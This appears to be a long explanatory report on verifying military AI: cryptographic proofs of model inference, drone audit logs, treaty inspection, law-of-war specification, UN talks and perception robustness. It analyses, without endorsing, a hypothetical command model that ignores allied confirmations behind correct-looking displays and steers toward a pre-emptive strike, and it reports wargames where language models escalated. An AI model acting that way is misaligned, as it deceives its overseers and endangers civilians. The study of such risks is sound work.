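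Much of this consists of proving very large sums, using a method called sumcheck. Suppose the owner claims that the four numbers 2, 3, 5 and 10 add up to 20. They are the values of one formula when x and y are each 0 or 1:

f(x, y) = 2 + 3x + y + 4xy

1. The owner adds up over y and sends the result, 5 + 10x. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 6, for which 5 + 10x is 65. The owner sends f(6, y) = 20 + 25y. Trying y = 0 and y = 1 gives 20 + 45 = 65.
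3. The checker picks a random y, say 3, which gives 95, and asks the owner to reveal f(6, 3) in a way that the commitment can confirm. It is also 95, so the claim stands.

An owner who falsely claimed 21 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false line almost certainly has a different value from the true one. The owner then has to send another false line in the next round, and so on until the final value doesn't match the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion numbers takes about 30 rounds. Zero-knowledge versions also mask the owner's replies so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

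The checker does very little work, but the owner has to process every number. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning, a light form of retraining, on a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles one layer at a time. The figures in the table are the developers' own and come from different machines, so they aren't directly comparable. A token is a word or part of a word.

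| System | Model | Time to prove | Compared with ordinary running |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 22 seconds per pass | not given |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | not given |
| VeriLoRA (fine-tuning) | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes per step | about 1,000 times |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | about 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 72 to 94 times |

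Systems for proving a language model's computations have improved rapidly. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presented one for GPT-2, which is tiny by today's standards. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on a 400-billion-weight model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

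FlashProve's 9 seconds per request is an average. Solberg notes that it processes requests in batches of 24, so a whole batch takes nearly four minutes. That is quick enough for an inquiry but too slow for a decision about an incoming missile.

FlashProve has limits that matter to a military buyer. It handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a staff's planning documents contain, and by default each proof covers a single token of the reply. It also applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. None of 192 replies generated with ordinary, rounded arithmetic matched that version's first choice of token at every position, according to Ticong in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. A headquarters would therefore have to field and test the whole-number version.

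Sable has the same drawback. On one set of texts, its whole-number model predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions, although two other models lost less than 2 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Sable proves whole replies, but it isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that it would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and he recommends it for open models and trusted auditors.

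The proof-checking software can have bugs too. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove FlashProve's protocol sound, but doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

Checking only a sample of a computation takes much less time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that seals every intermediate value of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only those along one path through the network. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a 7-billion-weight model. A single sample check can miss tampering elsewhere in the network, but sampling could be the better choice for routine audits, which give many chances to catch someone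 who cheats repeatedly.

### The right model can still give the wrong answer

Even if the headquarters has a valid proof that model version 7 scored the bus 0.61 as a missile launcher, the model was still wrong. The proof shows only that nobody swapped the model or altered its output. It doesn't show that the image was genuine, that the major saw the score or that 0.61 was enough to justify a strike. In an assurance case, the proof can support the subclaim that the version in service is the one tested, but not the other subclaims.

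Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, imagine a worse case. A nuclear command system displays correct authentications and an ally's confirmations, while the underlying model ignores the confirmations and moves towards recommending a pre-emptive strike. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* described the same scenario for security engineers in June 2026. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows a real limit of logs, which record a model's inputs and outputs but not why those inputs led to those outputs. Storing the model's own explanation doesn't solve this, because the explanation is another output.

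Investigators who have the exact model and inputs can test whether the ally's confirmation affected the recommendation. They can delete the confirmation from the inputs and run the model again, many times if its answers vary. If the recommendation doesn't change, the confirmation probably made no difference.

### Records that a rival can check

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. The two kinds of weapon can differ only in their software, which an owner can change after an inspection, so they proposed checking each attack afterwards instead of checking drones in advance.

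1. The control station records what the operator saw and did, and the codes of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box", so called because its design is open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time of the attack command.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the drone, which separately records when the weapon fires.
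4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the contents of both boxes.
5. If they later question an attack, the state hands over the original record, and they check that its hash matches.

If the console logged the command at 14:05:10 and the drone fired at 14:05:12, the times are consistent with human control. If the drone fired first, the command can't have caused the shot. But a command logged before the shot doesn't prove that a person gave it, since software at the console could have issued it. A drone that never received a glass box leaves no record.

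*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) updates the scheme. Inspectors would investigate attacks that were chosen at random or looked suspicious, such as those involving a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that would need an unrealistic number of operators. Altmann acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically studied how a state might cheat, and that the boxes still need development and testing.

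*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) proposes looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation. Ukraine and Russia lose huge numbers of drones, and investigators can recover flight logs, video and components from the wreckage. A drone that couldn't receive remote commands almost certainly operated autonomously. A specialised AI chip is weak evidence that the drone acted autonomously, since a human may still have chosen the target, but Kallenborn thinks the absence of such a chip would be strong evidence that the drone had no autonomous capability.

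For systems with no physical platform, such as a staff agent, inspectors would have to examine the software or the computers it runs on. Fujimoto and Benz compare this with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one, but a model gives off no such signal. They propose that states agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to share, with protections for secrets, and monitor the computing power used for military AI.

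Several papers address the computing side. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a computing cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence of its use without requiring a chip that both sides trust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is closer to the neutron detector. It reports measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia processor drew, including while the processor trained a model under cover of its declared work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registries, site inspections and power monitoring with the methods of nuclear inspectors.

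These methods suit limits on training very large models but are much less useful against small ones, because a state could train a target recogniser with a few million weights on an ordinary workstation. The fingerprinting paper also does not cover undeclared computers. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that computing power may track risk more closely in military AI than in general AI, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

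States do sign treaties without such checks. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40 per cent of the weapons these agreements regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect some of these rules, such as the ban on blinding lasers. But a secret autonomous mode could be more useful in a war than a blinding laser, so states would be more tempted to cheat.

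### Secrecy, bandwidth and capture

Officers may object that a good audit record would also be useful intelligence for an enemy, since it shows what the sensors can see and how the force chooses targets. Altmann replies that the owner hands over only hashes at first, and the originals months later, when they no longer matter to the fighting. He adds that stolen hashes would be useless to an enemy, which is slightly too optimistic because the time stamps would show when and how often each console ordered an attack. Zero-knowledge proofs hide a model's weights but can also leak information. Infobae reports that FlashProve reveals the model's structure, and that the time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights.

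Recording attacks takes little bandwidth if the drone or control station stores the video and sends only its hash. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes for 1,000 attacks would fit in 32 kilobytes, while a single minute of good video can take up nearly 40 megabytes. Proofs of a model's computation are much larger than hashes. Over a link of one megabit per second, a FlashProve proof would take two and a half minutes to send and a Sable proof about 19 minutes, so they make sense in a headquarters but not on a drone at the front.

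An enemy who captures a drone may try to read its records or use its keys to forge new ones. Engineers can have the drone encrypt each record with a public key and keep the private key at home, so the drone can write entries but can't read them. Once the owner reports the loss, others can reject anything signed with that drone's key afterwards. Entries whose hashes had already reached headquarters remain trustworthy, but the rest are suspect. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann proposes sending the records to the control station just before the attack.

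The investigators Kallenborn envisions may have only the drone's wreckage. They could still examine its components, but if its log is encrypted to keep an enemy from reading it, they would need the key from the state they suspect.

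## The case that some military uses cannot be verified

An investigator with a complete record of a strike still needs a standard to judge it against. She can check compliance with an order to stay inside a boundary by comparing the flight path with the map. But the record alone can't establish whether the commander met a duty to avoid excessive harm to civilians, because she has to decide what "excessive" meant in those circumstances.

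Critics of verification argue from this difference that, for some uses of force, nobody can turn the most important requirement into a specification, because it depends on facts that no sensor detects and on values that nobody has put into numbers. Engineers then verify a substitute, such as "the target scored above 0.9 as a tank", and an attack can be unlawful even if the proof is flawless. More testing doesn't solve this, because testers can mark an answer wrong only if they know the right one, and competent military lawyers can disagree about whether a strike was excessive.

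The claim that some military uses cannot be verified is stronger than the claim that verification is slow or expensive, and faster tools wouldn't refute it. Whether it is true depends on the requirement being verified.

### Three kinds of requirement

| Kind | Example | What a machine needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Stay inside the valley and stop after two hours | A position, a map and a clock |
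| Procedural rules | Don't launch before the commander approves | A trustworthy log of who did what, and when |
| Judgements under the law of war | Don't attack civilians or cause them excessive harm | Facts about people's status, and a way to weigh lives against military advantage |

Diplomats at the United Nations have drafted rules that mix all three. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, would limit how long such a weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it attacks. A programmer could easily turn those limits into code. The draft also says that a weapon should not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. This is a procedural rule, but someone still has to define "significantly".

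The same draft requires distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means telling civilians from combatants, and precautions are the feasible steps that spare civilians. Proportionality, the ban on excessive civilian harm, looks as though it should fit into a formula:

expected civilian harm ≤ k × expected military advantage

An analyst can estimate the left side, at least in lives. The right side has no agreed unit, and states have never agreed on a value for k. The advantage also depends on plans that a weapon's sensors can't detect. Suppose destroying a bridge would probably kill three civilians. On Monday the enemy needs the bridge to bring up a brigade. By Tuesday the brigade has crossed elsewhere and the bridge no longer matters. The drone's camera shows the same bridge and the same people on both days, but the strike may be lawful on Monday and unlawful on Tuesday.

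### One rule of engagement, taken apart

Suppose the order for an armed drone reads: "Once the battalion commander has approved the mission, attack enemy tanks in the valley between 14:00 and 16:00, unless the expected harm to civilians would be excessive." With P again meaning "at some earlier time", an attack on object x at time t is allowed only if all of these hold:

- 14:00 ≤ t ≤ 16:00
- position(x, t) is inside the valley boundary
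- P approval(commander, mission)
- TANK(x)
- ENEMY(x, t)
- not EXCESSIVE(x, t)

The terms in capitals need human judgement, some much more than others.

| Term | What software can check | What a person has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The clock | Nothing further |
| Position | Coordinates against a map | Where the boundary runs |
| Approval | A signed entry made before the attack | Whether the commander understood what she approved, and when the approval lapses |
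| TANK | A recogniser's score, with a tested error rate | Whether a burnt-out hull or a recovery vehicle counts |
| ENEMY | Markings, location, the lack of a friendly radio signal | Whose tank it is if both armies use the model, and whether its crew is surrendering |
| EXCESSIVE | Nothing directly | The whole question |

Half of the sentence translates into ordinary logic, much as the medical-evacuation clause did. The last term is harder, and a condition that a sensor can measure, such as "no person detected within 100 metres", is a poor substitute for it, though engineers will be tempted to use one. That condition would forbid an attack on a tank because its own crew is standing beside it, and would permit an attack on a tank next to a block of flats where everybody is indoors.

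Permitting an unlawful attack is a worse error, though, than forbidding a lawful one, because the first kills people and the second reduces military effectiveness. The specification can therefore permit only attacks that any competent lawyer would call proportionate, such as one on a tank in open desert with no building for five kilometres, and forbid everything else. It doesn't have to define "excessive" for every case. The critics' argument is weakest for these clear situations but remains strong in towns, where they are rare.

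### How well people and machines translate the rules

Even rules that logic can express may be translated incorrectly, as one of the airline-booking checks was. The chance of an error also grows with the number of rules. If a translator has an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each rule right, the chance of getting all ten rules in a set right is only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). A lawyer can correct the mistakes only if she can read the logic.

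Language models could apply the rules without any translation, but, as ARMOR 2025 found, they are weaker on proportionality.

DARPA has tried to measure the judgements instead of defining them. Its ASIMOV programme, which began in 2024, is meant to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. A scale of difficulty could help a commander decide which missions to keep away from a machine, even if nobody ever defines "excessive". No error rates from the programme seem to be public as of December 2026, so it has not yet provided much evidence for either side.

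### What the Red Cross objects to

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or that target people. It doesn't hold that every autonomous weapon is beyond control. Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit, told AFP that warships have long had defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles. He considers the risks relatively limited at sea, against objects with a recognisable signature, according to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*.

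The first ban rests on the legal duty of people to weigh the harm an attack may cause. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. People must still weigh the harm before the weapon has found its target, and they can do so only if they can foresee its effects and keep them within limits. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore treats predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability as ways of carrying out the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

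The second ban is about how quickly a person's legal status can change. A tank is still a tank twenty minutes after a weapon is activated, but by then a soldier may have been wounded or surrendered, and the law protects him. The label "armed combatant", correct at activation, would be wrong when the weapon fired. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people wouldn't carry a significant risk of violations. This is an experienced legal judgement, and the ICRC offers no failure rates to support it. The ICRC also fears that the weapons would spread to criminals and to police forces, which may use force only as a last resort.

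Gisel also objects that these weapons reduce people to data and let a machine process decide who lives and who dies, an objection that would still apply with a better recogniser.

For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC would allow only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its example of what to exclude is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to ordinary passengers before the strike. This is a sensible way to move a requirement from the third kind towards the first, because a camera can recognise a tank but can't tell from a bus's appearance whether it is still carrying soldiers. Some judgement is still needed. Gisel pointed out that a munition searching for enemy radars might find one on infrastructure that civilians also use.

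### Generative AI and strikes that nobody can reconstruct

Some engineers would set limits by technology instead of by target. Mary Cummings, a robotics researcher and former US Navy fighter pilot, has called for a ban on generative AI in any form of weapon control, because such models make confident errors that nobody can reliably predict. A safeguard that enforces a geographic boundary, for example, wouldn't catch a model falsely identifying a tank inside it. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, has objected that AI developers are substituting weaker tests of their own for the safety thresholds that defence systems traditionally had to meet.

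Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, put more of the blame on institutions. They think the technical faults of language models are often manageable, but that armed forces have set up human oversight in ways that make real control unlikely. They consider one arrangement unverifiable, which they call "human beyond the loop". In this arrangement, an AI system selects targets, nobody logs its reasoning in a form that reviewers can interpret, and no one can later trace how its output led to a death. An inspector therefore cannot tell compliance from violation. They want treaties to deal with this category first.

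The category of military uses that cannot be verified is useful because states could keep a use out of it by requiring logs, a minimum time for review and an independent inquiry after an incident. But Küsters and Conradie expect too much from showing operators the model's chain of reasoning as a remedy, since that text is also a model output and may not show how the model reached its answer.

Their evidence is uneven. They cite a simulated nuclear crisis in which three recent language models never chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, and a Stanford wargame in which all five models showed patterns of escalation. They acknowledge that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to real operations. The results are a good reason not to assume that a general-purpose model will show restraint, but they concern strategy and have little bearing on whether engineers can limit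 a tank-hunting drone's behaviour.

They also write that it "appears increasingly certain" that Claude, Anthropic's language model, identified the Iranian girls' school as a target. They cite a Substack post and a Guardian article whose title begins "AI Got the Blame for the Iran School Bombing". This is thin support for such a serious claim, and reporting elsewhere gave outdated data as the cause.

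### Passing legal review and breaking the law

States already have a procedure for catching unlawful weapons early. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military target, and whether a treaty bans it outright. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that the duty probably binds every state as customary law.

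This review covers the weapon and its expected use, while most of the law on attacks applies to one attack at a time. A rifle can pass the review, and a soldier can still murder a prisoner with it. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that generated targets in Gaza, could in principle have met the formal criteria. The problem was mainly how the military used them, because they produced so many targets so quickly. Suppose a reviewer approves a tool assuming that a staff of fixed size will examine 20 recommendations a day for 20 minutes each. If the tool produces 400 a day, the same staff has one minute for each. The reviewer's conclusion then no longer holds, even though the software and its error rate haven't changed.

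A review can also become outdated. Models change after deployment, so Assaad and Dorsey suggest continuous or repeated reviews. Uses change as well. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators experimented with it until it became a targeting tool. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and say it should trigger a new review.

The methods described earlier could fix part of this problem. A reviewer could attach conditions to her approval, such as a particular model version, a maximum number of recommendations per day and a list of permitted functions, and a guard could block the tool from running outside them. This would have caught the jump from 20 to 400. It would do less to ensure compliance with the law. Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely build in safeguards for assessing proportionality, and that doing so is arguably not technically possible.

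### Keeping the judgement with people, for a short time

Supporters of verification mostly accept that last point. They propose proving that a system follows the physical and procedural rules, and leaving the rest to a commander. This works well for a decision-support agent if the officer examines each recommendation. It is harder for a weapon that searches for targets on its own, because the commander makes her judgement when she activates it and must partly predict the circumstances of a later attack.

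How good the forecast is depends on how long it has to last. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter the valley at random, on average once every ten hours, and that the valley is empty when the search begins. The chance that at least one arrives during a search of t hours is

1 − e^(−0.1t)

| Length of search | Chance that a civilian vehicle arrives |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 1% |
| 2 hours | 18% |
| 24 hours | 91% |

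Doubling the number of roads into a search area would roughly double the rate of arrivals. So limits on time and place, which a machine can check, also make the commander's judgement more likely to stay true until the weapon fires. Real traffic isn't random (people flee along the same road at the same time), so she would need local data and a wide margin.

The ICRC asks for restrictions of this sort, and the experts' draft of December 2025 includes them. The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest about a weapon that searches for tanks in open country for six minutes. They still disagree sharply about a munition that loiters over a city for a day, and about any weapon that looks for people.

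### Comparing machines with people

The other common reply is that people also misjudge, so an imperfect specification may be good enough if a machine makes fewer unlawful attacks than the soldiers it replaces. Russia told other delegations in September that autonomous weapons have big advantages for complying with humanitarian law, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Assaad and Dorsey accept that properly constrained AI could improve humanitarian outcomes, but think the reports from Gaza suggest the opposite. Küsters and Conradie say there is no evidence that AI-enabled targeting is reducing civilian casualties.

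The comparison is fair in principle, but it has to include the number of targets as well as the error rates. Suppose analysts nominate 100 targets a month and get 10 per cent wrong, while a machine nominates 1,000 and gets 5 per cent wrong. The machine's error rate is half the analysts', but it makes 50 mistakes a month instead of 10. Küsters and Conradie quote an estimate by Dorsey that only about 90 per cent of the targets the Israeli systems identified were legitimate, which would mean about 100 mistakes in every 1,000. They give no figure for unaided analysts working on the same cases, so the estimate can't show whether the systems did better or worse than people.

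A proper trial would give both the same case files and have independent lawyers mark the answers. It would need lawyers who usually agree, but not a formal definition of "excessive". Where the lawyers disagreed, the trial couldn't show which side was right.

### What the UN talks decided

The experts' group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. In July 2026 the group's draft report still required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A United Nations transcript shows that the chair at one point proposed requiring both the operation and the effects of a weapon to be predictable. Human Rights Watch urged states to keep these provisions.

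The final report, adopted by consensus in September, dropped all four words. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that some states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the text, which also lost its references to design and development. The United States sought flexibility on human judgement, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

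Some of the difficulty was technical. According to another United Nations transcript, Australia told the meeting that the terms have separate technical meanings. A recogniser that mislabels 1 image in 200 makes a predictable number of errors over a year, but whether it will mislabel any single image is unpredictable. A treaty that requires "predictable" weapons therefore has to specify which kind of predictability it means. States also disagree about evidence. Australia wanted the text to call for realistic simulations, while Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, cautioned against relying on them.

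The surviving text is weaker but still has some substance. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, said afterwards that the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. States can hardly meet that requirement without some kind of testing. But the text sets no threshold and is not binding, and Türkiye stated for the record that its references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. An outside inspector would want source code and training data, but Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require states to share them, a United Nations transcript shows.

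The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference doesn't appear to have set any standard for verification or predictability, so the four words may or may not return to the text by 2028.

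### What would change minds

Supporters of verification assume that the law gives a clear answer in some situations. One could test this by having several military lawyers independently review the same hundred files on tanks in open country. If they often disagreed about which attacks were lawful, that would cast doubt on the idea of a safe, checkable set of situations. It would also cast doubt on the idea if real strikes obeyed every written limit on target, place and time but still hit protected people more often than the commanders had forecast.

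The ICRC's objection to unpredictable weapons should soften if testers independent of the manufacturer ran field trials in which users recorded the expected effects in advance and the actual effects stayed within those predictions. For weapons aimed at people, the trials would have to include soldiers who surrender or fall wounded after the weapon is activated, and the weapon would have to hold fire in nearly every such case. By the rule used earlier, a weapon that passed 300 of these cases without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 in 100.

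To change their minds, Küsters and Conradie would need to see states let outsiders reconstruct strikes, including the ones that went wrong. No trial result would satisfy someone who thinks a machine, however accurate, should never decide to kill a person.

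## Whether guarantees survive bad sensing, new conditions and an enemy

People agree fairly well on which vehicles are tanks, though not on which attacks are excessive. But nobody can write down a rule for which images show a tank. This affects most of the guarantees that engineers offer, because proofs, guards and symbolic planners work from a description of the world that often comes from a learned recogniser. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

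### What a specification of perception leaves out

A complete requirement for a tank recogniser would be:

for every image x, label(x) = "tank" exactly when x shows a tank

To check that a recogniser would identify tanks correctly in every possible image, a verifier would need a way to determine which images show tanks. A program that could do that would already be a perfect recogniser. Developers instead use a collection of labelled photographs, which specifies the right answer only for the images it contains.

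A robustness requirement is much easier to write:

label(x′) = label(x) for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε

This property contains only numbers and comparisons, so verification tools can handle it. But if a pixel has 256 possible shades and ε is 2, the proof covers only changes that make pixels up to two shades lighter or darker. It doesn't cover mud on the hull, a shadow across the turret or a view from the other side, which can change pixels by dozens of shades.

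The requirement also doesn't ensure that the first label is right. A program that labels every image "tank" satisfies it. If the recogniser mistakes a school bus for a tank, the proof shows only that it will keep making the mistake when the image changes slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby object that people really want accurate perception from a recogniser, rather than robustness.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by first working out what the whole system needs from its perception. If a drone must stay 10 metres from every obstacle, its perception has to detect each obstacle in time and locate it accurately, but needn't identify it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety system could draw a cautious box around every object. A geofence guard is simpler still, since it needs only the aircraft's position. A weapon that attacks tanks can't avoid the problem this way because it has to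 identify them.

### Three looks and one decoy

Suppose a recogniser errs on 1 per cent of looks, and the drone attacks only if three looks agree. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

If the cause of an error affects every look in the same way, the second and third looks add nothing, and the error rate stays at 1 in 100. Even a rare shared cause matters. Suppose 1 scene in 10,000 contains something that defeats every look, and the remaining errors are independent. All three looks are then wrong in about 1 scene in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate from the first calculation.

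An enemy can make this much worse, because the 1 per cent is an average over scenes that testers chose. If he finds a decoy that fools the recogniser on most looks, he can put fifty of them in the valley. He needs an error that persists from one look to the next, and ideally from one drone to the next, because another look will probably correct a random error. A force makes it easier for him to fool many drones if it installs the same recogniser on all of them.

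Bloomfield and Rushby describe several attacks that researchers have demonstrated on image recognition: changes too slight for a person to notice that alter a network's label, masks that disrupt a given network on any image, and small patterns on real traffic signs that cause misreadings. The last kind is the most relevant to a battlefield because the attacker doesn't need access to the camera or its software. The usual robustness proof covers only small changes to each pixel, so it doesn't apply to a sticker that changes a few pixels by a lot.

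Using different kinds of sensor makes a decoy more expensive. A painted dummy may fool a camera, but it needs metal to resemble a tank on radar and a heater to resemble one in infrared. But the software still has to combine the readings. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software kept changing how it classified the pedestrian, partly because a crude priority scheme relied first on one sensor and then on another.

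The car's maker could also have used a separate safety system, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many such systems use the main system's description of the world. If a pedestrian is missing from that description, both systems will miss her. They also warn that developers will keep finding new difficult scenes as they collect more data. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any training set would have included such a scene.

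An experiment on aerial images shows how easily engineers could mistake different models for independent ones. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Airbus, trained two networks, YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, to draw a box around a runway seen from an approaching aircraft. They found no clear correlation between the accuracy of the two networks' boxes across images, which looks encouraging for anyone who wants to use one network to check the other.

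Both networks, however, did poorly at drawing boxes that contained the whole runway. They scored 96.9 and 98.1 out of 100 on the usual accuracy measure, which rewards boxes that overlap the runway well, but only 0.8 and 1.3 when the team required the box to contain the whole runway. This test is severe, since a box one pixel short fails. But the landing system looks for the runway's corners only inside the box, and its estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable if it finds fewer than three. Both networks had learned from the same 11,546 synthetic images, so a second network trained this way would have been a poor check on the first.

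### Detecting unfamiliar input

Another remedy is to detect images unlike those in the training data and withhold the label. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tests this on radar images of ten types of military vehicle. The researchers, from the US Navy, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the engineering company Dynetics, had both real images and carefully matched simulations of each type, but trained the recognisers only on the simulations.

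Recognisers trained only on simulated images were right just 11 to 26 per cent of the time on a set of real images. Adding heavy random noise to the simulated images during training raised this to between 73 and 92 per cent.

The detector works on the 256 numbers that a recogniser computes just before it chooses a label:

1. It computes these numbers for a large set of reference images like those used in training.
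2. For each reference image, it measures the distance to the nearest other one.
3. It sets a threshold that 99 per cent of these distances fall below.
4. It flags a new image if its distance to the nearest reference image is above the threshold.

The team trained 50 recognisers and examined four in detail. The table gives the range across those four.

| Images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly identified |
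|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | not applicable |
| Random noise | 100% | not applicable |

The detector flagged everything unrelated to the task, such as the photographs, but it was poor at predicting whether the recogniser would identify a vehicle correctly. It flagged far more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, although the recognisers did better on the simulated images. On the steeper images, the recogniser with the most flags was also the most accurate, but this may be chance, as there were only 114 images of two vehicle types.

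The best of the four recognisers made 172 mistakes on the 1,345 real images from similar angles. The detector flagged 96 of those mistakes and missed 76. It also flagged about 336 images the recogniser had identified correctly, so an officer reviewing the flags would have found more than three correct identifications for every mistake. The detector missed more than half of the worst recogniser's mistakes. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection can't replace a measure of performance. They used some of these real images to choose the noise level, so accuracy on new ones could be lower.

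None of these images came from an enemy. The detector's main weakness against an enemy is that a good decoy produces numbers close to those of a real tank, so the detector may not flag a decoy as unfamiliar when the recogniser confidently misclassifies it as a tank.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a range, or a set of labels, that will contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose surveyors have measured the true positions of 19 buildings, and engineers sort the drone's errors in locating them from smallest to largest. The 18th is 4 metres. If the next building is the same sort of case as the first 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th is therefore at least

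18 ÷ 20 = 90%

If a planner adds a 4-metre allowance to its safety distance, the allowance will be large enough at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee does not require anyone to understand the network or assume that its errors follow a bell curve. But a finite bound at 99.99 per cent needs at least 9,999 examples, and with exactly that many, the bound is the largest error seen.

The method assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, which means they would be just as probable in any other order. This assumption would fail if the engineers measured the 19 buildings in summer and the drone flew in snow, or if the enemy hung netting over the walls. The 90 per cent is also an average across all buildings. If a tenth of them are under trees, the allowance could be enough for only 18 per cent of those and 98 per cent of the buildings in the open, and the overall rate would still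 be 90 per cent.

Zouzou and colleagues applied the method to their runway detectors by enlarging each box, moving each side by 7 to 12 pixels on average. They wanted at least 70 per cent of boxes to contain the whole runway, so they allowed each of the four sides to be wrong 7.5 per cent of the time. On the test images, which included real photographs, between 73.9 and 77.1 per cent of the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway. The score on the strict measure rose from about 1 to between 53 and 57.

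That is a large gain from a small change that didn't require retraining the networks. But about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway, far too many for an aircraft that depends on them to land. A higher target would require larger boxes. The guarantee also covers only the boxes a network draws, so it doesn't help when the network misses the runway altogether.

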